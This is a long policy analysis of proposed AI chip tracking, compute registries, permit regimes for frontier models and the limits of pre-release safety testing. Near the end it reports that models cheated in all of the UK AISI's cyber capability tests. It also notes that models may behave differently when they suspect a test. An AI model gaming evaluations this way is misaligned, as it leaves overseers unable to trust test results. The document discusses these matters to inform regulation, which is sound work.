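Location signals are harder to fake. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the round trip. The reply cannot travel faster than light, so

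distance to the chip ≤ (signal speed × round-trip time) ÷ 2.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply 4 milliseconds after sending a request, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away along the cable. A reply from Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. An owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but can make it look closer only by extracting its secret key and putting it in another machine. The method can only identify the region a chip is in, which is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China.

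The method has two weaknesses. A chip disconnected from the internet sends no reply, so an official knows only that something needs explaining. The method also shows nothing about renters. A company in Shanghai can use a chip over the internet while the chip stays at the location listed in its export papers. The November rule matters more for that problem.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a chipmakers' trade group that includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Nvidia representatives told Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster cosponsors the bill and has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. In November,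 according to Lau and colleagues, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips, which is better evidence that the requirements are feasible.

Security specialists also worry that tracking features could give attackers a new way in. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies for the bill, replies that the software would only confirm a chip's approximate region and could not show what models or data the chip was processing. This addresses the concern about spying more fully than the concern about security, because any extra code that runs on a chip and communicates with an outside server can contain bugs, whatever information it is designed to send.

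Officials could use the Chip Security Act's records to find a data centre abroad, but the bill would not let them switch off its chips, which is one of the most contentious proposals. CSIS describes the draft as prohibiting anything that would degrade a chip's cybersecurity or disable its functions without due process. The bill therefore would not create "offline licensing", in which governments would license the use of AI chips through the hardware itself. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses such a system as a possible future step.

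Based on the evidence in early December, the bill will probably become law. Eastland's sources said it had changed little on its way into the annual defence bill, whose final text was due within days. The White House could still ask for revisions. A year earlier, Nvidia lobbied with White House support against the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority in buying AI chips, and negotiators dropped it from that year's defence bill.

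### How many chips get through

Supporters of chip tracking cite an estimate that smugglers diverted 140,000 advanced chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, to China in 2024. The estimate comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and is the middle of a range from about 10,000 chips to several hundred thousand. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) bases it on indirect evidence rather than a count. That evidence includes China's long record of smuggling American technology and the strong incentives to do so, since American chips outperform the legal alternatives and come with better software.

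The width of the range matters because 140,000 chips could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about three weeks, if they were all as fast as H100s and sat in one place, while 10,000 would take more than nine months. In practice, smuggled chips are scattered among many buyers, so even the middle estimate does not imply a single cluster of 140,000 chips.

Criminal cases give a partial check on the CNAS range. In March 2026 federal prosecutors accused three people of plotting to send China AI chips worth $2.5 billion, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. At the prices implied by the CNAS figures, roughly $36,000 to $50,000 a chip, that would buy 50,000 to 70,000 chips. The charges are unproven, the alleged conduct may span more than one year, and part of the money may have paid for the servers around the chips. Still, if prosecutors can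 prove anything near that amount, the bottom of the CNAS range looks too low.

The Megaspeed case is less certain but shows more about registries. Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company accused of passing restricted chips to China, was a major Nvidia customer. Lau and colleagues, citing The New York Times, write that Commerce Department agents investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. On 23 November 2026, Commerce put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, which restricts exports to them.

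Nvidia and the agents already knew that Nvidia was selling to Megaspeed, and nobody disputed it, so a registry of buyers would only have confirmed the sales. The open questions were where the chips went afterwards and who was using them. Answering those requires location checks, customer checks and an agency willing to press the case.

American authorities have sometimes hidden tracking devices in server shipments that they thought were at high risk of diversion, according to a Reuters investigation described in SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025). These devices can help build a case about one shipment, but they cannot show how many chips go missing overall.

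Renting has offered a less visible way to get restricted chips. *China's Procurement of Restricted NVIDIA AI Chips*, by the commercial research firm Exovera, finds evidence that suppliers provided restricted hardware, and access to it, through contracts written as services. Government policy on legal sales can also matter more than smuggling. By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, more than six times the middle estimate for smuggling in 2024. None of those chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since stopped sending its H200 chips to China.

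### What the records would show about two developers

Suppose there are two American developers. Developer A owns its 50,000 chips and keeps them in Texas, while Developer B rents 1,000 from an American cloud company.

| Text | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 model law | Hardware permit if its model is high-concern; a new application before a substantial expansion | Names its cloud provider when it registers its training plan |
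| SB 1047 | No customer check, because it owns the chips | No check; it uses too little computing |
| S. 5616 | No customer check; data centre at about half the reporting threshold | No customer check |
| Commerce rule, November 2026 | Nothing to file | Nothing to file |
| Chip Security Act | Nothing to file | Nothing to file |

B's 1,000 chips would need almost eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so SB 1047's check would not have applied to B. The result for A is more awkward, because A can train a model above that threshold in under two months, yet only the 2024 model law would reliably give the government a record of its hardware. Even that law would do so only if officials placed A's model in the high-concern tier.

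If A built the same data centre in Malaysia, the Chip Security Act would apply to all 50,000 chips. It would apply even to 1,000 chips, because the committee's text covers any exported product in the listed classes and sets no minimum order. If the Malaysian operator rented significant computing power to a company headquartered in Beijing, the November rule could require a licence. An American developer that trains in the United States would still be subject to neither the Act nor the rule.

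### Arguments for and against a domestic registry

The best argument for a registry is that chips are unusually easy to track. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that officials can detect large amounts of computing power, count it and deny people access to it, and that very few companies can produce it. Data and algorithms have none of these properties. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), one manufacturer, Taiwan's TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. A regulator could trace chips from TSMC to their buyers, which would be hopeless for a product with thousands of makers.

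Registration is also more practical because a data-centre chip costs about as much as a new car, and governments already register cars. If recording a chip and each later transfer cost an owner $20, that would be about 0.05% of the price of a $40,000 chip. The larger costs would come from inspections, delayed sales and disputes over records, and those depend on how the agency behaves. thezvi doesn't mind repeated applications for hardware permits if they are fast and cheap when nothing is wrong, but doubts that a government office will reliably keep them that way.

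Some companies would object more to the disclosure than to the expense. A record of 50,000 new chips arriving at one address in March would reveal roughly how large a developer's next model could be and when to expect it. A competitor would pay for that information, and a foreign intelligence service would want the whole list. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, defending the Chip Security Act, notes that chip operators already monitor each chip's power use and temperature. That is a fair reply about location data, but companies can't choose their regulator as they can their suppliers. Limiting the registry to quarterly totals would protect more secrets but make missing chips harder to trace.

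A law that starts with new sales misses chips already in use, so a developer could train its model entirely on chips it bought before the law took effect. The solution is to require owners to declare existing chips by a fixed date and to check their declarations against makers' old sales records, though resales will have left gaps in those records. S. 5616 partly avoided the problem because its reports covered every large data centre, whatever the age of the chips.

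Opponents also argue that controls drive customers to foreign chips. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the export rules for weapons. Foreign manufacturers then marketed satellites free of American parts, and the American industry suffered. He fears the same for chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. But American export limits had already held back Huawei's competitors in China, so those sales show little about how a buyer in Brazil or Indonesia would react to location checks. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that verification could instead draw customers to American chips, by making it easier for honest owners to prove that they have not passed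 chips on.

For a registry of American buyers, the satellite comparison is weaker still. If the law defined chips by performance instead of by maker, a developer in Texas could not avoid registration by buying Huawei's chips. Foreign chips do limit what regulators can learn from the registry about the rest of the world. In April 2026 China opened a computing cluster for scientific research with 60,000 chips, and the company behind it, Sugon, says it designed the core chips itself, according to Henan Provincial Government's *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (2026). No American registry would list that cluster. Sugon claims that it matches the world's best, but the number of chips is a poor measure of the cluster's power without their speed.

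Small training runs are harder to detect because a registry only shows where hardware is concentrated. A run like B's would not stand out among millions of ordinary cloud jobs, and distillation or better training methods could make it more dangerous than its size suggests. Lowering the reporting threshold to 1,000 chips would cover B, but also many universities and ordinary businesses.

A developer could also split a large training run across many sites. A's 50,000 chips would fit into 50 sites the size of B's. Jules Robins, one of the few others who read the 2024 model law closely at the time, told thezvi that new research might let developers train frontier models without gathering specialised chips in one place. thezvi agreed that this could eventually defeat hardware monitoring, but expected the method to stay inefficient for some time because chips in different places often sit idle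 waiting for one another's results. If A owned all 50 sites, a registry that added up holdings by owner would still show the full 50,000 chips. If A rented the sites from 50 providers under different company names, officials would need every provider's customer records and the names of the people behind each company to see that all 50 customers were A.

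## How a permit application would be decided

Officials could learn from a chip registry that Developer A owns 50,000 chips in Texas, but they would need another power to stop A from releasing a dangerous model. The 2024 model law has the most detailed procedure for using that power. If officials placed A's new model in the high-concern tier, A would need four separate permits.

### The agency and its four permits

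A would apply to the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, whose head the President would appoint and the Senate confirm. According to thezvi, the draft bars senior officials from owning AI-related stock and from having worked at a frontier developer in the previous three years. After leaving, they could not lobby for three years and could accept only "reasonable compensation". These rules make officials less likely to favour a past or future employer, but they also exclude many of the people best able to judge A's application, since few people outside the leading companies have trained a frontier model. thezvi worried about officials moving between the agency and the industry, but thought the rules might be too harsh. To attract staff, the agency could hire faster than usual and pay 150% of base pay for many posts.

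thezvi also asked someone with experience of getting legislation passed to read the draft. This reader called it "a very good v1" but thought a new agency was a serious mistake, because an existing one would already have managers and enforcement staff.

The draft requires a separate permit for each of four activities:

| Permit | What it covers | When A must apply again | Main criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
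| Hardware | One specific collection of machines | Before substantially changing or adding to it | Customer identity checks, cybersecurity, protection against physical theft |
| Training | One system, with the features A declares in advance | Before adding other features | Maximum intended capabilities and why they are safe; a theory predicting how capabilities will develop; a plan for surprises, including a full halt; a compute limit and schedule; protection against the model escaping |
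| Weights | Possession of one set of weights | For each new set | Protection against theft, limits on access, customers' identities, how dangerous the weights are |
| Deployment | The final model, for a specific set of users | Before substantially changing the model or its users | Evidence of alignment; traceability; controls on use in countries without adequate AI safety laws; protection against risky modifications; a monitoring and shutdown plan; the risk that the model spreads by itself or speeds up AI research; the risk of help with weapons or hacking |

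Alignment here means that the model reliably behaves as its developer intends, even in unusual conditions.

Existing systems are exempt, but A would often have to apply again for new ones. If it first offered its model to 200 hospitals and later to the public, it would need a new deployment permit. If it trained the model further to improve its medical answers, it could also need new training and weights permits. thezvi could not tell whether "features" included the software around a model. On one reading, A would need a permit to add a button to its website but not to make the model faster, even though the speed change matters more for safety.

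### What the application has to show

Officials would also score A's application on A itself. The factors thezvi lists include A's plans for liability insurance and for detecting and reporting incidents, its record of forecasting what its models will be able to do, and its resources, abilities and reputation. Officials could require outside audits, attempts to break into A's systems, limits on computing, watermarks or insurance. If they left out any precaution on the draft's list, they would have to explain why.

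The draft leaves the scoring rules and the pass mark to the agency, and those choices could matter more than the criteria. Suppose the agency marked each of the seven deployment criteria out of ten and approved any application with at least 70% of the total. An applicant could score nine on six criteria and one on the risk of helping someone build a weapon, and still get a permit with 55 out of 70, or 79%. The agency could prevent this by setting a minimum mark for each criterion. thezvi thought the criteria were a great start but wanted more of them to be fixed requirements. Otherwise, a company could spend heavily on chips and staff without knowing which shortcoming would lead the agency to refuse the permit.

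The agency would have to update its criteria at least once a year. A new federal rule of this kind normally takes effect after 60 days so that Congress can review it first, but the agency could skip the wait if delay would add to a major security risk. Congress could still reject the rule afterwards. Federal law bars an agency from reissuing a rule that is substantially the same as one Congress has rejected, but the draft would weaken that check by treating a rule as different if a single important threshold or consequence changed by 20%. If Congress rejected a requirement for 100 hours of outside testing, the agency could bring it back at 80 hours. thezvi, who defends most of the draft, wanted this provision removed.

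### Three judges and sixty days

A panel of three officials, whom the draft calls AI Judges, would decide A's application. The agency's head would appoint the judges, and the agency would choose three at random for each case. Private technical evaluators would assist them. According to thezvi, the panel would have 60 days to evaluate the application and could approve it, refuse it, impose conditions or ask for revisions. The drafters acknowledged that the agency might lack the capacity to meet this deadline.

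The waits add up when permits follow one another. A's training run takes 90 days. If A applied for its four permits one at a time and each took 60 days, it would need 330 days from its first application to release. If it could apply for hardware and training together, and later for weights and deployment together, the total would fall to 210 days. At $2 per chip-hour, leaving 50,000 chips idle for 60 days would cost $144 million, two-thirds as much as the training run. A could avoid much of that loss by using the chips to run an older model for customers while it waited.

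Random selection makes it harder for a developer to lobby the right judge in advance, but it also makes decisions less predictable. Suppose a third of the judges would refuse A's application, and panels decide by majority. The chance of a refusal is

3 × (1/3)² × (2/3) + (1/3)³ = 7/27 ≈ 26%.

Two panels considering identical applications would then disagree 38% of the time. If two-thirds of the judges would refuse a more dangerous model, a single panel would approve it 26% of the time, but a developer allowed to try a second random panel would win approval 45% of the time. thezvi saw no easy way to handle resubmissions under random selection. Sending them back to the original panel would at least remove the advantage of resubmitting an unchanged application.

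A developer who was refused a permit could appeal to a fixed board, which could consider the case afresh, and then to the courts. thezvi thought this was backwards, because the developer gets extra chances even though the worst mistake here is to approve a dangerous model. Criminal courts give defendants extra protection because the worst mistake there is to punish an innocent person. The draft partly corrects this by giving legal standing to a second official, who can challenge an agency head for not being cautious enough. Jules Robins praised this feature in his comments to thezvi. Appeals are still worth having, because an agency might refuse a permit for political reasons, and the developer would need a way to contest that.

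### Narrow systems and open weights

Developers of some specialised systems could use a form of less than two pages. The draft's examples include self-driving cars, fraud detection, weather forecasting, search engines and image generators. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, criticised the draft in *Reason* magazine for regulating harmless software. Green-Lowe, in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, replied that the draft explicitly exempted systems such as weather models. By thezvi's account, these systems qualify for the short form, so their developers would have a light duty but would still have to apply.

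A's model is general-purpose, so it would have to go through the full process. thezvi argued that access to the short form should depend on what a system can do, because its developer's stated purpose may reveal little about its other abilities. Robins gave the example of a model for predicting supply and demand. The best way to build one might be to train it to forecast events worldwide, and a model with such broad knowledge could be dangerous in other ways.

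If A wanted to publish its weights, it would face the same deployment criteria and fail most of them. It could not trace or shut down copies on other people's computers, control where people used them, or stop people from modifying them. Users could also train away the model's safeguards, so A's evidence of alignment would be worth little. Under the draft, officials would have to weigh the benefits of open development against the difficulty of removing a dangerous model from the market, and could not refuse a permit automatically. thezvi could not see how any open-weight model in the high-concern tier could satisfy the criteria.

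Chilson had also claimed that the draft would force open-source projects to track their users. Green-Lowe answered that such projects would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to apply the safety rules fairly. This only partly answers the claim, because officials would still score any open-source project in the high-concern tier on traceability and on how well it knew its customers. Most open-source projects would fall below that tier.

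### Penalties for going ahead anyway

If A trained its model after a refusal, or knowingly broke a condition of its permit, those responsible would face 10 to 25 years in prison for a felony under the draft. But using or improving a frontier model without ever applying would be a misdemeanour, with six months to a year in prison and a fine. A developer that expected a refusal would therefore risk a lighter penalty if it never applied. thezvi disliked this incentive and thought a light penalty made more sense for people who merely use an unlicensed model than for those who knowingly improve one. Congress could fix this by making it a felony to knowingly train a high-concern model without a permit, whether or not the developer had applied.

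S. 5616, as introduced in the U.S. Congress, had a milder version of the same flaw. Anyone who knowingly deployed a model after officials had prohibited it could go to prison for up to 10 years, but a developer that never submitted its test results would face only a civil fine of up to $1 million a day.

### Private auditors in the 2025 version

The 2025 model law kept the permit but gave most of the technical work to private auditors. According to the Center for AI Policy, a federal office called the Frontier AI Administration would review the audits and could demand more safeguards before granting the permit. Developer A would not have to go through this process unless its other training pushed its spending past the $1 billion threshold.

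In a 2025 appeal for donations, Green-Lowe described the revision as "more Republican-friendly" because it relied more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy. He also argued that requiring audits by law would strengthen the auditors. Some developers already hire outside evaluators voluntarily, but these evaluators have little bargaining power because a developer can refuse an audit. As a result, they often have to rush and test a preview version that lacks some of the final model's capabilities. Under the 2025 law, an auditor could insist on testing the final model, because the developer would need an adequate audit to get its permit.

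The weak point is the auditor's relationship with its client. If developers choose and pay their auditors, a firm known to be strict may lose business to a more lenient one. The federal office is supposed to catch poor audits, so it would still need staff who could recognise them, though fewer than if it examined every application itself. The draft therefore gives the office special powers to recruit technical staff.

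A permit would not protect a developer from lawsuits. The 2025 law would let the federal government sue when a model created a major security risk, and let groups of people sue if they had suffered at least $1 billion in tangible damage. Green-Lowe argues that this is needed because a company will always know more about its model than the government does, and it has a reason to act on what it knows if it can still lose money after getting a permit.

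The Center for AI Policy acknowledged that the 2025 version was ambitious by Congress's standards, but described it as roughly the minimum needed to protect humanity. The $1 billion exemption is hard to reconcile with that description, because training cost is a poor predictor of danger.

### How bills in Congress tie release to testing

Under S. 5616, developers would have run the required tests themselves, using an evaluation the new Commerce office had designed. If the office chose to open a review, it would have had to finish within 90 days of accepting the developer's notice. It could have prohibited release if the model posed "insufficiently mitigated" weapons or cyber risks. It would have had to explain its decision to the developer, who could have asked for a second review or appealed to the Secretary of Commerce, with 90 days for each.

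The bill in the U.S. Congress did not expressly ban releasing a model during the review. A could have submitted its results on Monday and released the model on Tuesday, unless the office had issued regulations to close the gap, which it had the power to do. If A had published the weights on Tuesday, a prohibition two months later would have come too late. The office also could not have required tests for any other kind of risk. Green-Lowe criticised the bill for doing nothing about models that do not share human values, or about AI upsetting the global balance of power.

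Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Under the bill, the government would test models trained with more than 10^26 operations through a new Department of Energy programme. A developer could not deploy such a model unless it took part in the programme and gave the department the information it asked for, which could include the model's code and weights. Violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no pass mark, so A could lawfully release a model that did badly in the tests as long as A had cooperated with them.

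Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would go much further. Their bill of 23 September 2026 would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Developers could not get permission to build such a system, regardless of test results.

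The 2024 model law might have reached nearly the same result through its "extremely high-concern" tier. The agency would have had to consider whether there was a mathematical proof that such a system was aligned, and whether the system was inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction or replicate on its own. thezvi expected any system that belonged in the tier to fail these tests for the foreseeable future.

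### Why developers might release too early

Permits are meant to correct for the difference between what a developer can lose and what the public can lose. Suppose developer A is worth $10 billion and its model has a 1-in-200 chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $500 million, but A cannot pay more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $50 million. Extra safeguards that removed the danger for $80 million would prevent far more expected damage than they cost, but they would cost A more than its own expected loss. These figures are invented, but the gap exists whenever a possible disaster would cost more than the company could pay.

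Lawsuits cannot close this gap, because a court cannot collect money the company doesn't have. Compulsory insurance, which the 2024 model law would let officials require, closes part of it. An insurer with $50 billion at stake would insist on better safeguards, though it might also refuse to cover a risk that nobody can price. A company's reputation and its employees' concerns can also make it careful. Green-Lowe accepted that some developers might behave responsibly, but thought it unreasonable to bet the world's future on every one of them "always" doing so. That is a good argument for a rule that binds all developers, but it does not show that a government panel would judge the risk better than A does.

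### Delay and the race with China

President Trump has used the argument about China against a much lighter measure than a permit. In May 2026 he called off signing an executive order on AI security, saying it "gets in the way" of the US lead over China, and on 2 June he signed a revised version (Loring, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Oversight by Invitation*). A commenter on thezvi's review objected similarly to the 2024 model law, which he thought treated America as the only country with real computers. He expected countries with fewer rules to move ahead quickly, though he thought this would bring them closer to disaster.

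How much a permit review slows A's research depends on which activity needs the permit. If A needs permission only to release a model, it can start training the next one during the review. Each release comes 60 days later, but the research does not slow much. A training permit would slow it more. If A trains a new generation every 180 days and has to wait 60 days before each one, its cycle grows to 240 days, and it completes three generations in two years instead of four. A could shorten the wait by applying early, but it would have to predict the next model's capabilities before it had finished studying the current one.

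S. 5616 would have applied to a developer in Shanghai that wanted to offer its model to Americans, because the bill's coverage depended on where a model's users were. The developer would not wait for an American permit to train, however. Enforcing the bill would be difficult against a company with no American offices and nearly impossible against weights on a foreign website.

### Favouritism and newcomers

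The reputation factor is the most troubling part of the 2024 criteria. Officials need some way to recognise an applicant that follows the letter of the rules while planning to evade them. But a new company has no reputation, and an official could cite a bad reputation to hide a political grudge. thezvi, who agrees with most of the draft's aims, did not trust the process as written and warned that the factor could lead officials to deny Elon Musk a permit or shut out newcomers in general.

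Fixed costs also weigh more heavily on small developers. If an application cost $5 million in staff time and outside testing, it would add about 2% to A's $216 million computing bill. For Developer B, whose training run costs $1.4 million, it would be more than three times the computing bill. But B would need a permit only if its small model proved dangerous, and the 2025 version would exempt B entirely. Large developers would carry most of the burden, which weakens the claim that permits mainly protect incumbents. A company just below the $1 billion threshold would still have a reason to stay there.

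The 2024 draft would require the agency to report statistics to Congress every year. If these compared refusals and waiting times for large and small applicants, legislators could detect favouritism. With perhaps a few dozen decisions a year, though, they would need several years of data to distinguish it from chance.

The objection to official discretion may also apply to the present system, which has no permit law. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Early that month the administration reportedly completed its framework for voluntary testing but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. The think tank calls the arrangement a licensing system and argues that it is voluntary "in name only" when officials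 punish companies that refuse their requests. Both organisations want stronger rules, so they have a reason to describe the present system harshly. Under the 2024 model law, a developer would have published criteria, a deadline and an appeal. A hostile official could still rule against the developer, but the developer could challenge that decision in court.

### Whether an agency could do the work

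The number of applications would determine how large the agency had to be. Suppose ten developers each make six substantial changes to their models a year, and each change needs new training, weights and deployment permits. The agency would receive 180 applications a year. If three judges spent ten working days on each, the agency would need 24 full-time judges, before counting technical staff, hardware permits and appeals. A broad reading of "features" could multiply the number of judges needed.

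The closest existing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reports that the center has an operating budget of $15 million and estimates that it would need at least $84 million a year for the tasks the administration's AI Action Plan gives it. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger version of the center with high-security computers. This version would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up, then $67 million to $155 million a year to run.

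Neither estimate includes a permit system with judges and appeals, so both are better read as minimums. S. 5616 authorised $50 million for its review office and let it hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil-service rules. For comparison, $84 million is less than 40% of the computing cost of A's single training run. These sums are small for the federal government. Hiring would be harder than funding, because the agency would compete for a few specialists with the companies it regulates and could not give senior posts to anyone who had recently worked for them.

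An underfunded agency could miss its deadlines and leave harmless models waiting, or it could meet them by approving applications it had barely read. The second failure is worse, because a developer could then point to its permit as proof of safety.

### Disclosure and audit without prior approval

State legislatures have taken a different approach. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, but nobody has to approve the framework or the model. Catastrophic risk covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack.

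New York's RAISE Act follows the same approach and takes effect on 1 January 2027. By the time A releases a new model, it will have to publish a report that covers the model's intended uses, any restrictions on its use, a summary of A's risk assessment and the role of outside evaluators. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the full list. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that A can publish the report when it releases the model and can redact trade secrets. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will carry out the law. CSIS notes that developers will have 72 hours to report an incident.

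New York originally planned a stronger rule. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2025) covers the version that legislators passed on 12 June 2025, which would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer would have judged the risk itself, with no official reviewing the model beforehand, and would have faced the attorney general in court if it judged wrongly. The 2026 amendments removed the prohibition.

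From 1 January 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must report whether the developer complies with the law's section on safety frameworks, assess its internal controls and recommend improvements, according to DLA Piper (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) identifies this independent verification as the law's main advance on California's and New York's laws. Because the audits are yearly, a developer could release a model in February and not hear an auditor's criticism of its controls until December.

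An auditor who checks only whether a developer follows its own framework will not object if the framework is weak. The FRONTIER Act would address this weakness for a few companies. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a "large" developer would need a third party to certify that it followed its framework, but a licensed verifier would judge whether a "very large" developer's safety practices were good enough. A would not reach the very large tier with one $216 million model, so no outside auditor would have to judge whether A's safeguards were adequate.

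To guard against verifiers becoming too close to their clients, the bill would have Congress's auditors report every year on the verification market and on verifiers' independence from the industry, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The Commerce Department would have no veto before release, but could issue an emergency order if a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

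The developers disagree about whether anyone should be able to veto a release. Anthropic has proposed a system modelled on aviation regulation, in which the government could block or reverse a release, whereas the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block one, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). The institute also warns that the most important duties in OpenAI's blueprint, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, depend on prerequisites that the blueprint does not state. A permit office would face the same difficulty, because neither an auditor nor a judge can decide whether A's safeguards are adequate until someone has written a standard for adequacy.

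The proposals differ most clearly in what happens when officials take no action:

| Text | Who judges the safeguards before release | Can A release its model if officials do nothing? |
|---|---|---|
| Model law, 2024 | Three-judge panel | No |
| Model law, 2025 (if A passes the $1 billion threshold) | Private auditor, then a federal office | No |
| S. 5616 | A, using a federal test; officials may review the results | Yes, once it has sent in the results |
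| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Department of Energy tests the model, with no pass mark | Yes, if A has cooperated |
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | A | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act | A; a licensed verifier reviews only very large developers' practices | Yes |

### What a permit adds and what it costs

Disclosure works when someone can act on the information in time. If a developer reports that its model gives some help with nerve agents, customers can avoid it, journalists can write about it and a state can investigate, but none of them can delay the model's release while the developer improves the safeguards. That may be tolerable for a model on the developer's own servers, because the developer can still restrict access later. The case for a check before release is strongest when the developer plans to publish the weights, because it cannot recall them afterward.

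The cost of that check depends on how long it takes and how many models it covers. Suppose A's model would earn $700 million a year. A 60-day delay would postpone about $115 million of that. A would recover some of it later, but its customers would also go without the model for two months. If the model had the 1-in-200 chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, a review would have to remove about 23% of the $500 million in expected damage to justify a $115 million delay. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, the expected damage would be only $10 million, and even a perfect review would cost more than it saved.

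A permit rule therefore makes sense only if it singles out the few dangerous models and lets the rest through quickly. The 2024 model law's tiers and two-page form are meant to do this, but its 60-day reviews would also cover models that are merely near the frontier. A shorter first review, perhaps two weeks long, could clear most of those and leave the full 60 days for models with worrying results. Officials could rely on such a review only if a model's test results predicted well how it would behave after release.

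## What safety tests can and cannot show before release

A panel deciding on Developer A's model could use four kinds of test. In most, a bad result proves more than a good one, because testers can try only a small share of what users and attackers will try after release.

| Kind of test | What testers do | What a bad result shows | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | Set the model a harmful task, often with its safeguards off | The model can do the task under those conditions | Whether it could succeed with more time, better tools or expert help |
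| Safeguards | Try to get forbidden help from the finished product | Attackers can get past the protections | Whether a more patient attacker would succeed |
| Behaviour under pressure | Give the model a hard task and a chance to break the rules | The model sometimes breaks them | Whether it behaves as well elsewhere, or when it does not suspect a test |
| Human trials | Compare people who have the model with people who do not | The model helps people do something dangerous | Whether the trial was too small to detect the help |

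### Tests of dangerous capability

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, publishes some of the most detailed test results on AI models' hacking abilities. In April 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level exercises in which it had to break into a target and retrieve a hidden "flag". Before April 2025, no model could complete exercises that difficult.

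Real attacks require many such steps in a row, so AISI also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A full takeover requires 32 steps, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The network also had no active defenders, so AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them.

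In April, Mythos Preview failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. AISI warned against reading much into the failure because the model had got stuck on the simulation's ordinary office computers. In May, a newer version solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Officials could not have relied on the April failure as proof that the model's next version, only weeks later, would be safe.

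AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December it announced that two OpenAI models had solved it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra had been on the market since September. The 2024 model law allows 60 days for a whole review, less time than AISI took to build this test, so a permit agency would need its hardest tests ready before developers applied.

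The Zero Energy result also has limits, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error let the models reach protected internal systems from the start. But AISI regards its results as a minimum, and thinks bigger budgets or a human guiding the model could improve them.

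How testers run a test can change the score considerably. AISI has found that letting a model use more computing changes its measured ability, and that models cheated in all of its cyber capability tests. In June 2026 METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, published three incompatible estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. A pass mark for capability would therefore have to specify the computing budget, the tools and how to treat cheating, as well as the score.

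### Tests of safeguards

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking, the highest level in its own safety framework. OpenAI said the model had, among other things, built a complete browser attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. The company still released Astra, but with the stronger safeguards that its dangerous capabilities required.

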